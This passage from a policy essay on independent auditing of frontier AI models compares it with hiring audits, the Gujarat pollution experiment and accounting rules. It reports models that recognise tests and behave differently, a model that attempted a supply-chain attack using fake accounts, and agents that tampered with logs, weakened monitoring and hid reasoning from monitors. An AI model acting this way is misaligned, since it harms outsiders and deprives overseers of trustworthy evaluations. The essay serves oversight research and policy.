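The hiring auditors of 2020 would recognise most of the arguments about who picks an evaluator, who pays and who can edit the report. Frontier evaluators also face difficulties that hiring auditors did not, and not all of them favour the developer.

### The model may notice the test

The Northeastern team tried to hide its methods from pymetrics, but it did not need to hide anything from the software. A pymetrics model calculated a score from a player's 64 numbers, and the same numbers gave the same score whether they came from a real applicant or an auditor.

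A frontier model can often work out from its instructions and the files and tools around it that a situation is artificial. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

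The 96% does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, because a model can raise the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on. It may also raise that possibility during real work.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an older figure for Mythos Preview, which privately considered the possibility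 of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise over time.

cheema, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had not estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would count towards the 43%, and so would one that becomes more reckless.

A clean result loses most of its value if bad models get better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models would misbehave in real use. A test passes every good model and catches nine in ten of the bad models that don't recognise it. Bad models that do recognise it behave well and pass.

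| Bad models that recognise the test | Bad models that fail | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 of 910 (1%) |
| Half | 45 | 55 of 955 (6%) |
| Nine in ten | 9 | 91 of 991 (9%) |

Before the test, 10% of the models were bad. In the last row, the share is almost the same among models that pass. Only bad models fail, so a failure is equally informative in every row. Apollo Research (2026) described the worst case, a model that can both deceive and recognise tests, which could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently afterwards.

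Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

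Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nobody real is involved. That seems right, since the original targets were real and the model attacked them anyway. A developer can't dismiss a bad result just because the model suspected a test.

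Good results are harder to interpret in frontier evaluations. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation. In hiring, the auditor and the vendor could argue about whether an impact ratio of 0.85 was good enough, but neither had to consider whether the model had behaved differently because it was being audited.

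Another difference is that a frontier test can itself hurt outsiders, as the July incident showed. The Northeastern team fed fake employees into pymetrics's notebook, which could not have made anyone lose out on a job.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic. Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where they are doing real work, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

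Frontier models usually write out their reasoning and may mention there that they suspect a test, which gives evaluators an advantage that hiring auditors lacked. This advantage is shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK AISI post, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

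An evaluator who finds no mention of a test in a model's written reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't notice one, because models can reason without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. Only the developer of a closed model can grant this access.

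### Harm can come before there is a product

A pymetrics model could not affect applicants until an employer used it, so auditing the finished model was early enough to protect them. A frontier model can cause harm during training, or while the developer's own staff use it, months before it becomes a product. After the Hugging Face break-in, Apollo Research based its case for embedded evaluators on this risk.

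METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, called for developers to monitor their internal use of models, disclose how they would decide whether to scale up, and protect whistleblowers much better. It accepted that transparency sometimes weakens security. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers tests before release necessary, but thinks control should rest mainly on staged release, live data about a model's use, incident handling, and permission that a developer has to renew.

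This strengthens the case for letting evaluators inside, but also makes their job much harder to define. A hiring auditor could name the model and the period it had examined. An evaluator inside a frontier developer has to choose among training runs, saved versions of models, internal uses and security controls, all of which keep changing. The developer can give generous access to one of these and still withhold the one that matters. Apollo has made this complaint about its assignment at OpenAI.

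Evaluators can test a company's controls instead of a model. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Neither exercise had to be scheduled around a launch, and both found new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

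This resembles what the Northeastern team did when it played a dishonest client. A person looks for a way around the safeguards, so the result depends much less on whether a model behaves naturally during a test. But the finding goes out of date when the company changes its systems, which a frontier developer may do within weeks.

### Costs, credits and access

Northeastern University charged pymetrics $104,465 for an audit that took about four months of work. In October 2026, METR put the cost of model credits for six days of work at about $400,000, almost four times the price of that audit. It put the cost of a two-month inquiry at more than $10 million, over 95 times the audit's price.

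The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because credits are valued at the price customers pay, and supplying them presumably costs the developer less. They still cost far more than a university team could cover with a research grant. METR takes no fees but accepts free use of developers' models, so credits on this scale can come from the company it is investigating. A developer that donates $400,000 of computing could make an inquiry much harder by stopping halfway. A report based on donated credits should state who supplied them and whether the supplier could withdraw them.

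Donations cover part of the need. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about seven of the larger inquiries, but METR plans to spend the money on much else as well. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who described evaluators as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, read all the developers' safety claims and carry out every assessment that companies and governments requested.

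More money would not end evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate", so if a developer gives an evaluator less access next time, it may be hard to show that the developer has broken any rule.

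The need for access can influence even an evaluator that takes no money from developers. Donors support it and researchers join it partly because it can examine models that nobody else outside the company has seen. Only a handful of developers have such models, so losing access to one developer's models would greatly reduce what the evaluator can study. An evaluator that worries about this may soften its wording or choose a less awkward question, even if the developer never threatens it. Hiring auditors had more alternatives, since they could work for other vendors or for employers.

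Developers also depend on evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and people would notice if a developer dropped METR after a harsh report. The fear of losing access did not stop METR and Apollo from criticising the developers hosting them in late 2026, but it may have kept them from asking some questions, and an outsider can't see which questions were left out.

An AI developer may also benefit from an alarming result, whereas HireVue had nothing to gain from a finding of bias. A finding that a model can plan, scheme or break into computers is evidence to investors and customers that the model is powerful. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote such findings through how they grant access and what they feature in system cards. He also thinks scheming makes almost as good a headline when it happens in 1% of runs as when it happens in 50%.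 If he is right, commercial pressure could lead an evaluator to make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

Security requirements are another burden on small organisations. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target, so developers have good reason to demand strong protection. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* predicts that rising security requirements will make access harder to get. These requirements could also shut out university teams like the one that audited pymetrics.

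### Charities, firms and governments

HireVue and pymetrics picked a consultancy, a psychologist's private firm and a university team as their auditors. Outside testers of frontier models are more varied and have different reasons to find or overlook a problem.

METR and Transluce are nonprofits that exist to make AI safer. That mission gives them a reason to look hard for problems and to publish bad news. It can also lead staff who joined because they expected danger to read an ambiguous result as alarming, and it can make them accept poor terms. A commercial auditor might turn down a job that could damage its reputation, while people who think the stakes are enormous may decide that limited access is better than none.

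Other evaluators sell products. Apollo Research advertises a tool called Watcher on the same page where it argues for embedded evaluators, and lists monitoring among its main areas of work. A company that sells products in this area could benefit from a report that developers monitor their models badly. Apollo's argument about timing doesn't depend on this, because METR made it too, but readers should know about the product when Apollo reports on a company's monitoring. Accenture has a different interest because it is a major customer of the company it evaluates.

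Critics often object that evaluators, their donors and the developers' own safety staff belong to one small community. Much of that community has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money to AI safety. Gyges's version of the objection was about friendships and shared offices.

Bass (2026) alleged in a post on X that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion and is the main funder of a network that includes METR. He concluded that METR is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

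These figures are unverified, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were correct. A foundation that owned Anthropic shares could fund METR without Anthropic having any say in the grant. It would still have a conflict of interest, because a donor whose wealth depends on a company may not welcome a report that damages it. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR also announced backing from a funding collective whose members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but that doesn't show how much of its money comes from people with a stake in a developer. METR could settle the question by publishing its main donors and any large holdings they have in AI companies.

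A commenter on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* defended evaluators, arguing that expertise is scarce and that people also move between Wall Street and the agencies that regulate it. The commenter thought critics should point to specific decisions evaluators had got wrong, and called evaluators' fear of losing access to models a much better criticism than guilt by association.

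The commenter is right that a social tie doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. But conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely prove that a finding was changed, and accountants have to follow them even when no one has shown that they cheated. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator gentler with the company, but a shared belief that AI is dangerous might make it harsher. Admitting evaluators from outside this community would help with both problems.

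Governments also test frontier models, which they never did with hiring software. New York's consumer department enforced the bias-audit law but left the audits to firms that the companies hired. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has its own researchers. They have studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute doesn't need a developer's fees or a donor's approval, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release.

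A publicly funded evaluator can be independent of developers and still tell the public less than METR does. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a confidential American framework for deciding which frontier models developers can release. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, and the government produced 132 pages, which Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly". UK AISI has been much more open and published an investigation of the July incident in its own tests.

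### Few chances to be proved wrong

Employers keep records of whom they select, so Bommasani and colleagues could check, years after the Northeastern audit, how pymetrics's models had treated real applicants. An auditor who approves a biased hiring model may therefore be embarrassed later if someone obtains the data.

An evaluator who wrongly concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is low will probably never face such numbers. Most models that carry a small risk of disaster won't cause one. Suppose that a careful evaluator approves only models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and a careless one approves models with a 1 in 100 chance. The chance that an evaluator's record stays clean is:

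chance of a clean record = (1 − risk per model)^number of models

After 20 models, the chance of having had no disaster is 98% for the careful evaluator and 82% for the careless one. Both will most likely have perfect records, although the careless one has accepted ten times the risk on each model. If a disaster were bad enough, correcting the evaluator's reputation afterwards would be little use.

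The records may also be unreliable because AI agents may tamper with them, which biased hiring models never tried to do. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. OpenAI could still follow the agents' reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering it. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what AI agents do as critical security infrastructure, because agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

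Evaluators do get some feedback. Once a model is public, other people can find out whether it has abilities that an evaluator missed. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in and the July incident at UK AISI also help, because researchers can check whether earlier evaluations gave any warning. This feedback is better at correcting claims about what a model can do than claims about the chance of a catastrophe.

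More access won't solve this on its own. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared soon after the companies' September pledges and asked how to ensure the results would be useful. An evaluator who works on site and has the source code still needs a method for drawing conclusions that another expert could check. Hiring auditors had a crude method for adverse impact. Anyone with the selection rates could calculate the ratio and get the same number.

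No such calculation exists for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Huo (2026), in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported many questions about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence.

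OpenAI's plan to write safety cases with specific, testable claims would answer part of Cotra's objection. An evaluator with enough access can check, for example, a claim that a certain monitoring system covers every internal use of a model. But a claim that the remaining risk is acceptably low still depends on judgement, as METR's conclusions about Anthropic did in November.

The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates can't show who is right, since the attack or disaster may never happen. But they would make people commit to numbers in advance, and if several experts gave very different numbers based on the same evidence, the public would learn how little that evidence had settled.

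## Proposals to take the choice of evaluator away from the company

HireVue, pymetrics, New York's employers and the frontier developers all had a say in who examined them. Critics suspect that this makes auditors lenient, but these cases can't prove it because nobody knows what an auditor chosen by someone else would have reported about the same company. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

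### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under rules from 1996, each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater.

The scheme already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate from the board, which could withdraw it from those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors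 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The board approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The new rules had four parts:

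- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

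Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual air and water pollution under both sets of rules. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Plant picks and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
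| Re-checked dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as over the limit, but in the re-checks 59% were over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Firms that did so reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

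The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

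Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the board was likely to penalize them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

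The experiment can't show which of the four parts worked, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Some evidence suggests that the pay scheme did. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But every plant under the new rules got that change at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

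Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in work if plants still picked their auditors. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover its cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence for making all the changes together, but much weaker evidence for changing only who picks the auditor or only who pays.

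### What would have to hold for AI

A city could assign auditors from a list, pay them out of a fee on employers and re-check one audit in five. This design would suit hiring audits fairly well, because many firms can calculate an impact ratio and others can check it. The city would also need to act on the results, which New York has rarely done.

This approach is harder to apply to frontier AI, mainly because of the re-checks. A second team can rerun a test of what a model can do, although the result will depend partly on the team's tools and skill. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by measuring it again. If a fund paid evaluators according to how closely their risk estimates matched another team's, they would earn most by guessing the other team's estimates.

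The evaluators would also have to be roughly interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked on the plants in the first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use. Few groups evaluate frontier AI models, and they specialise. A group that studies biological weapons would be poorly suited to testing a model for deception, so a scheme would have to assign evaluators within each field, where there may be only two or three to choose from.

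OpenAI prefers testers who already know its systems, and an assigned evaluator may not know them. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem in other industries. They suggest assigning an auditor to the same client for more than one year where the client's business takes a long time to learn.

Random assignment also does not give evaluators more access. An auditor in Gujarat could learn most of what mattered by sampling a chimney and an outlet pipe. A frontier developer controls what an evaluator sees, so it could give a randomly assigned evaluator as narrow a task as it would give an evaluator it had picked.

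Finally, the old system in Gujarat was unusually bad. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audit reports were unreliable. Nobody has shown that frontier evaluators invent results, and METR has published conclusions that its hosts disliked. If there is less false reporting to remove, taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would probably produce a smaller gain than taking it away from plants did in Gujarat.

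### The comparison with financial accounting

Reformers more often use financial accounting as their model. Alex Engler made the comparison for Brookings in 2021, soon after the HireVue and pymetrics audits, and named three things that keep financial auditors careful.

The market, common standards and the government all constrain financial auditors. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, its auditor loses trust, as Ernst & Young did after missing about $2 billion of alleged fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Common standards limit how much auditors can leave out. The government reinforces both, because auditors who negligently allow a fraud can be liable for it and a national board oversees their work. Engler found none of these constraints in algorithmic auditing. A hiring model that discriminates doesn't bankrupt its vendor, and the people it harms rarely find out.

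Engler proposed standards for hiring audits that neither vendor's auditor had fully met. An auditor should have direct access to some combination of data, code and models, which ORCAA never used. It should not assume, as the Northeastern team did, that the company is acting in good faith, and it should look at combinations of race and sex even where the law doesn't require it. Engler thought that under clear standards, ORCAA's work for HireVue might count only as "a case study or review". But he left the choice of auditor with the company and relied on the contract to protect the auditor's independence.

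Companies also choose their own financial auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Accounting is therefore a precedent for supervising auditors, but a poor one for taking the choice of auditor away from companies.

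The PCAOB is an uncertain precedent even for supervision. Engler noted that it had made little use of its powers and that its effect on the market was unclear. Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays still matters in a supervised industry. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

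Accountants also rely on records that a company makes at the time of each transaction. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight of AI will begin too late. This applies particularly to the internal use of models. An evaluator who arrives months later can't reconstruct how a model was used if nobody kept logs.

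### Proposals for AI auditors

Two papers from 2022 looked beyond individual audit contracts to the rules and institutions that govern auditing. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, reviewed audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that requiring audits would achieve little unless lawmakers also designed the institutions that let outsiders take part. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people working in or near algorithmic auditing. They recommended mandatory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people a system could harm, and formal evaluation of auditors, perhaps through accreditation.

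Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, and to rate how much confidence each audit deserves on a four-level scale. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

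Many of the proposed safeguards would have changed earlier cases. Under the proposals, firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. A company could publish its own summary of an audit, together with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. HireVue would have had trouble getting such a statement for its January 2021 press release.

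On the choice of auditor, Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They write that letting companies pick has caused repeated problems in other industries, and that a fee which doesn't depend on the results isn't enough to prevent them. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company. They list several possible sources but recommend none, because they found little evidence on which works best:

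- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want an accurate audit. But this holds only for losses they have agreed to cover, and Brundage and colleagues themselves doubt that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.
- **A pool run by a regulator** is closest to the Gujarat design. It depends on the regulator's competence and on who controls its budget.
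- **A levy on the industry** would spread the cost. Two inquiries a year at each of five developers, at the $10 million that METR estimated for a two-month inquiry, would cost $100 million a year.
- **Business customers** in regulated fields could pay for audits of the models they use, though they may care little about models that a developer keeps for itself.

Fees from developers are a bigger problem here than client fees are in accounting, because there are few frontier developers to audit. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers would get at least a sixth of its fees, or about 17%, from one of them. To keep every client below 10%, it would need at least eleven. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors should take on other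 kinds of clients.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Brundage works for AVERI, which promotes frontier auditing. More demand for audits would benefit some of these groups, although the proposed limits on consulting and payment would also restrict them.

### What the rules require now

The European Union's rules go furthest of those already in use. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model's release, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs gains a presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed. Because the code leaves the search to the developer, the developer still chooses its evaluator,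 and it may be able to avoid the requirement by searching half-heartedly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an audit or set a standard for evaluators' independence. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to California's law, doesn't require an outside audit either.

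The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Obernolte's office describes it as a national standard with requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits. Under the bill's text (Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) assesses very large developers. The assessment covers a company's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring, so it is much broader than a test of one model.

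Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) made an earlier proposal for licensed private verifiers in 2019. In their "regulatory markets", a government would set the results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each company to hire one. Companies would still choose their own regulator from those licensed.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training that substantially modifies the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Brundage and colleagues warn that such thresholds become outdated, because developers can also improve results by using more computing when a model runs, which isn't included in a count of training operations.

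Anthropic has circulated a rival proposal, a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16 (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of certain disasters, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

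Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Something close to this happened in Gujarat, where prices fell below the cost of doing the work even though auditors needed a certificate and could lose it. The FRONTIER Act would require a licence, but the Gujarat evidence suggests that a licence achieves little unless somebody re-checks the work.

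The draft would also make it hard to act on a bad finding. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other areas, such as company security and the risks of automated AI research.

The table sets the rules and proposals side by side.

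| Rule or proposal | Outside evaluation | Who may do it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | required of signatories that can find an evaluator | independent, qualified outsiders | in use; signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | not required, but developers must describe their approach | no test of independence | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | not required | no test of independence | signed |
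| FRONTIER Act | required of very large developers | licensed organisations | before the House |
| Anthropic draft | required periodically | anyone who registers | under revision |

Neither federal proposal had become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had endorsed mandatory outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

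Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording that would override state laws "not precise enough", and the company promised to rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

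The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Such a standard might also override state rules, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Congress then set weak rules for evaluators, a state could not easily add stronger ones.

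### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that there are too few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. If a law required deep audits of every developer at once, some of the audits would be poor, as many in New York were.

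Brundage and colleagues reply that basic audits could probably cover the whole industry soon, with deeper ones to follow as the field grows. They would bring in university researchers, including graduate students, and let people without full accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor. But this takes time, and a shortage of auditors makes random assignment less useful because there may be only two candidates to draw from.

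Security is a stronger reason for giving developers some say. A company that must give outsiders access to its most valuable systems will want to know who they are. Companies already let financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers see sensitive material, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most secret items to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises. Protecting these systems doesn't require the company to choose the evaluator. A regulator could vet evaluators in advance, assign one for two or three years, and let the developer reject a candidate for a specific security reason, which the regulator would publish.

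Regulators may lack the skill to do this well. New York's consumer department, for example, missed most of the potential violations in the audits it reviewed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the job to a private nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and salaries high enough to attract specialists. The nonprofit could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, which is the closest equivalent in this field to the Gujarat re-checks. A government can also hire specialists directly, as the UK has done for its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff.

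Lawsuits could also deter good auditors. Engler wanted auditors to be liable when they clear a company that turns out to have broken the law, while Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, because a developer could sue over a finding that hurt its share price. A law could do both by protecting auditors from lawsuits by the companies they criticise while leaving them liable to people harmed by a negligent approval.

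Political control is the hardest objection to answer, because whoever appoints the evaluators can appoint friendly ones, or use hostile ones against a company the government dislikes. Hashim thinks this fear shaped Anthropic's draft, which he calls the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. Seen that way, open registration and a court hearing protect developers from political pressure, though they also protect a developer that deserves to be stopped.

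Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight board, fill many of its seats from outside the AI and auditing industries, and fund it from several sources. Such a board is hard to insulate. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made members of the PCAOB difficult to remove. An administration that wanted control of AI evaluators would also have little reason to share appointments with foreign governments. Donors and insurers could set up a board without waiting for any government, but developers would be free to ignore it.
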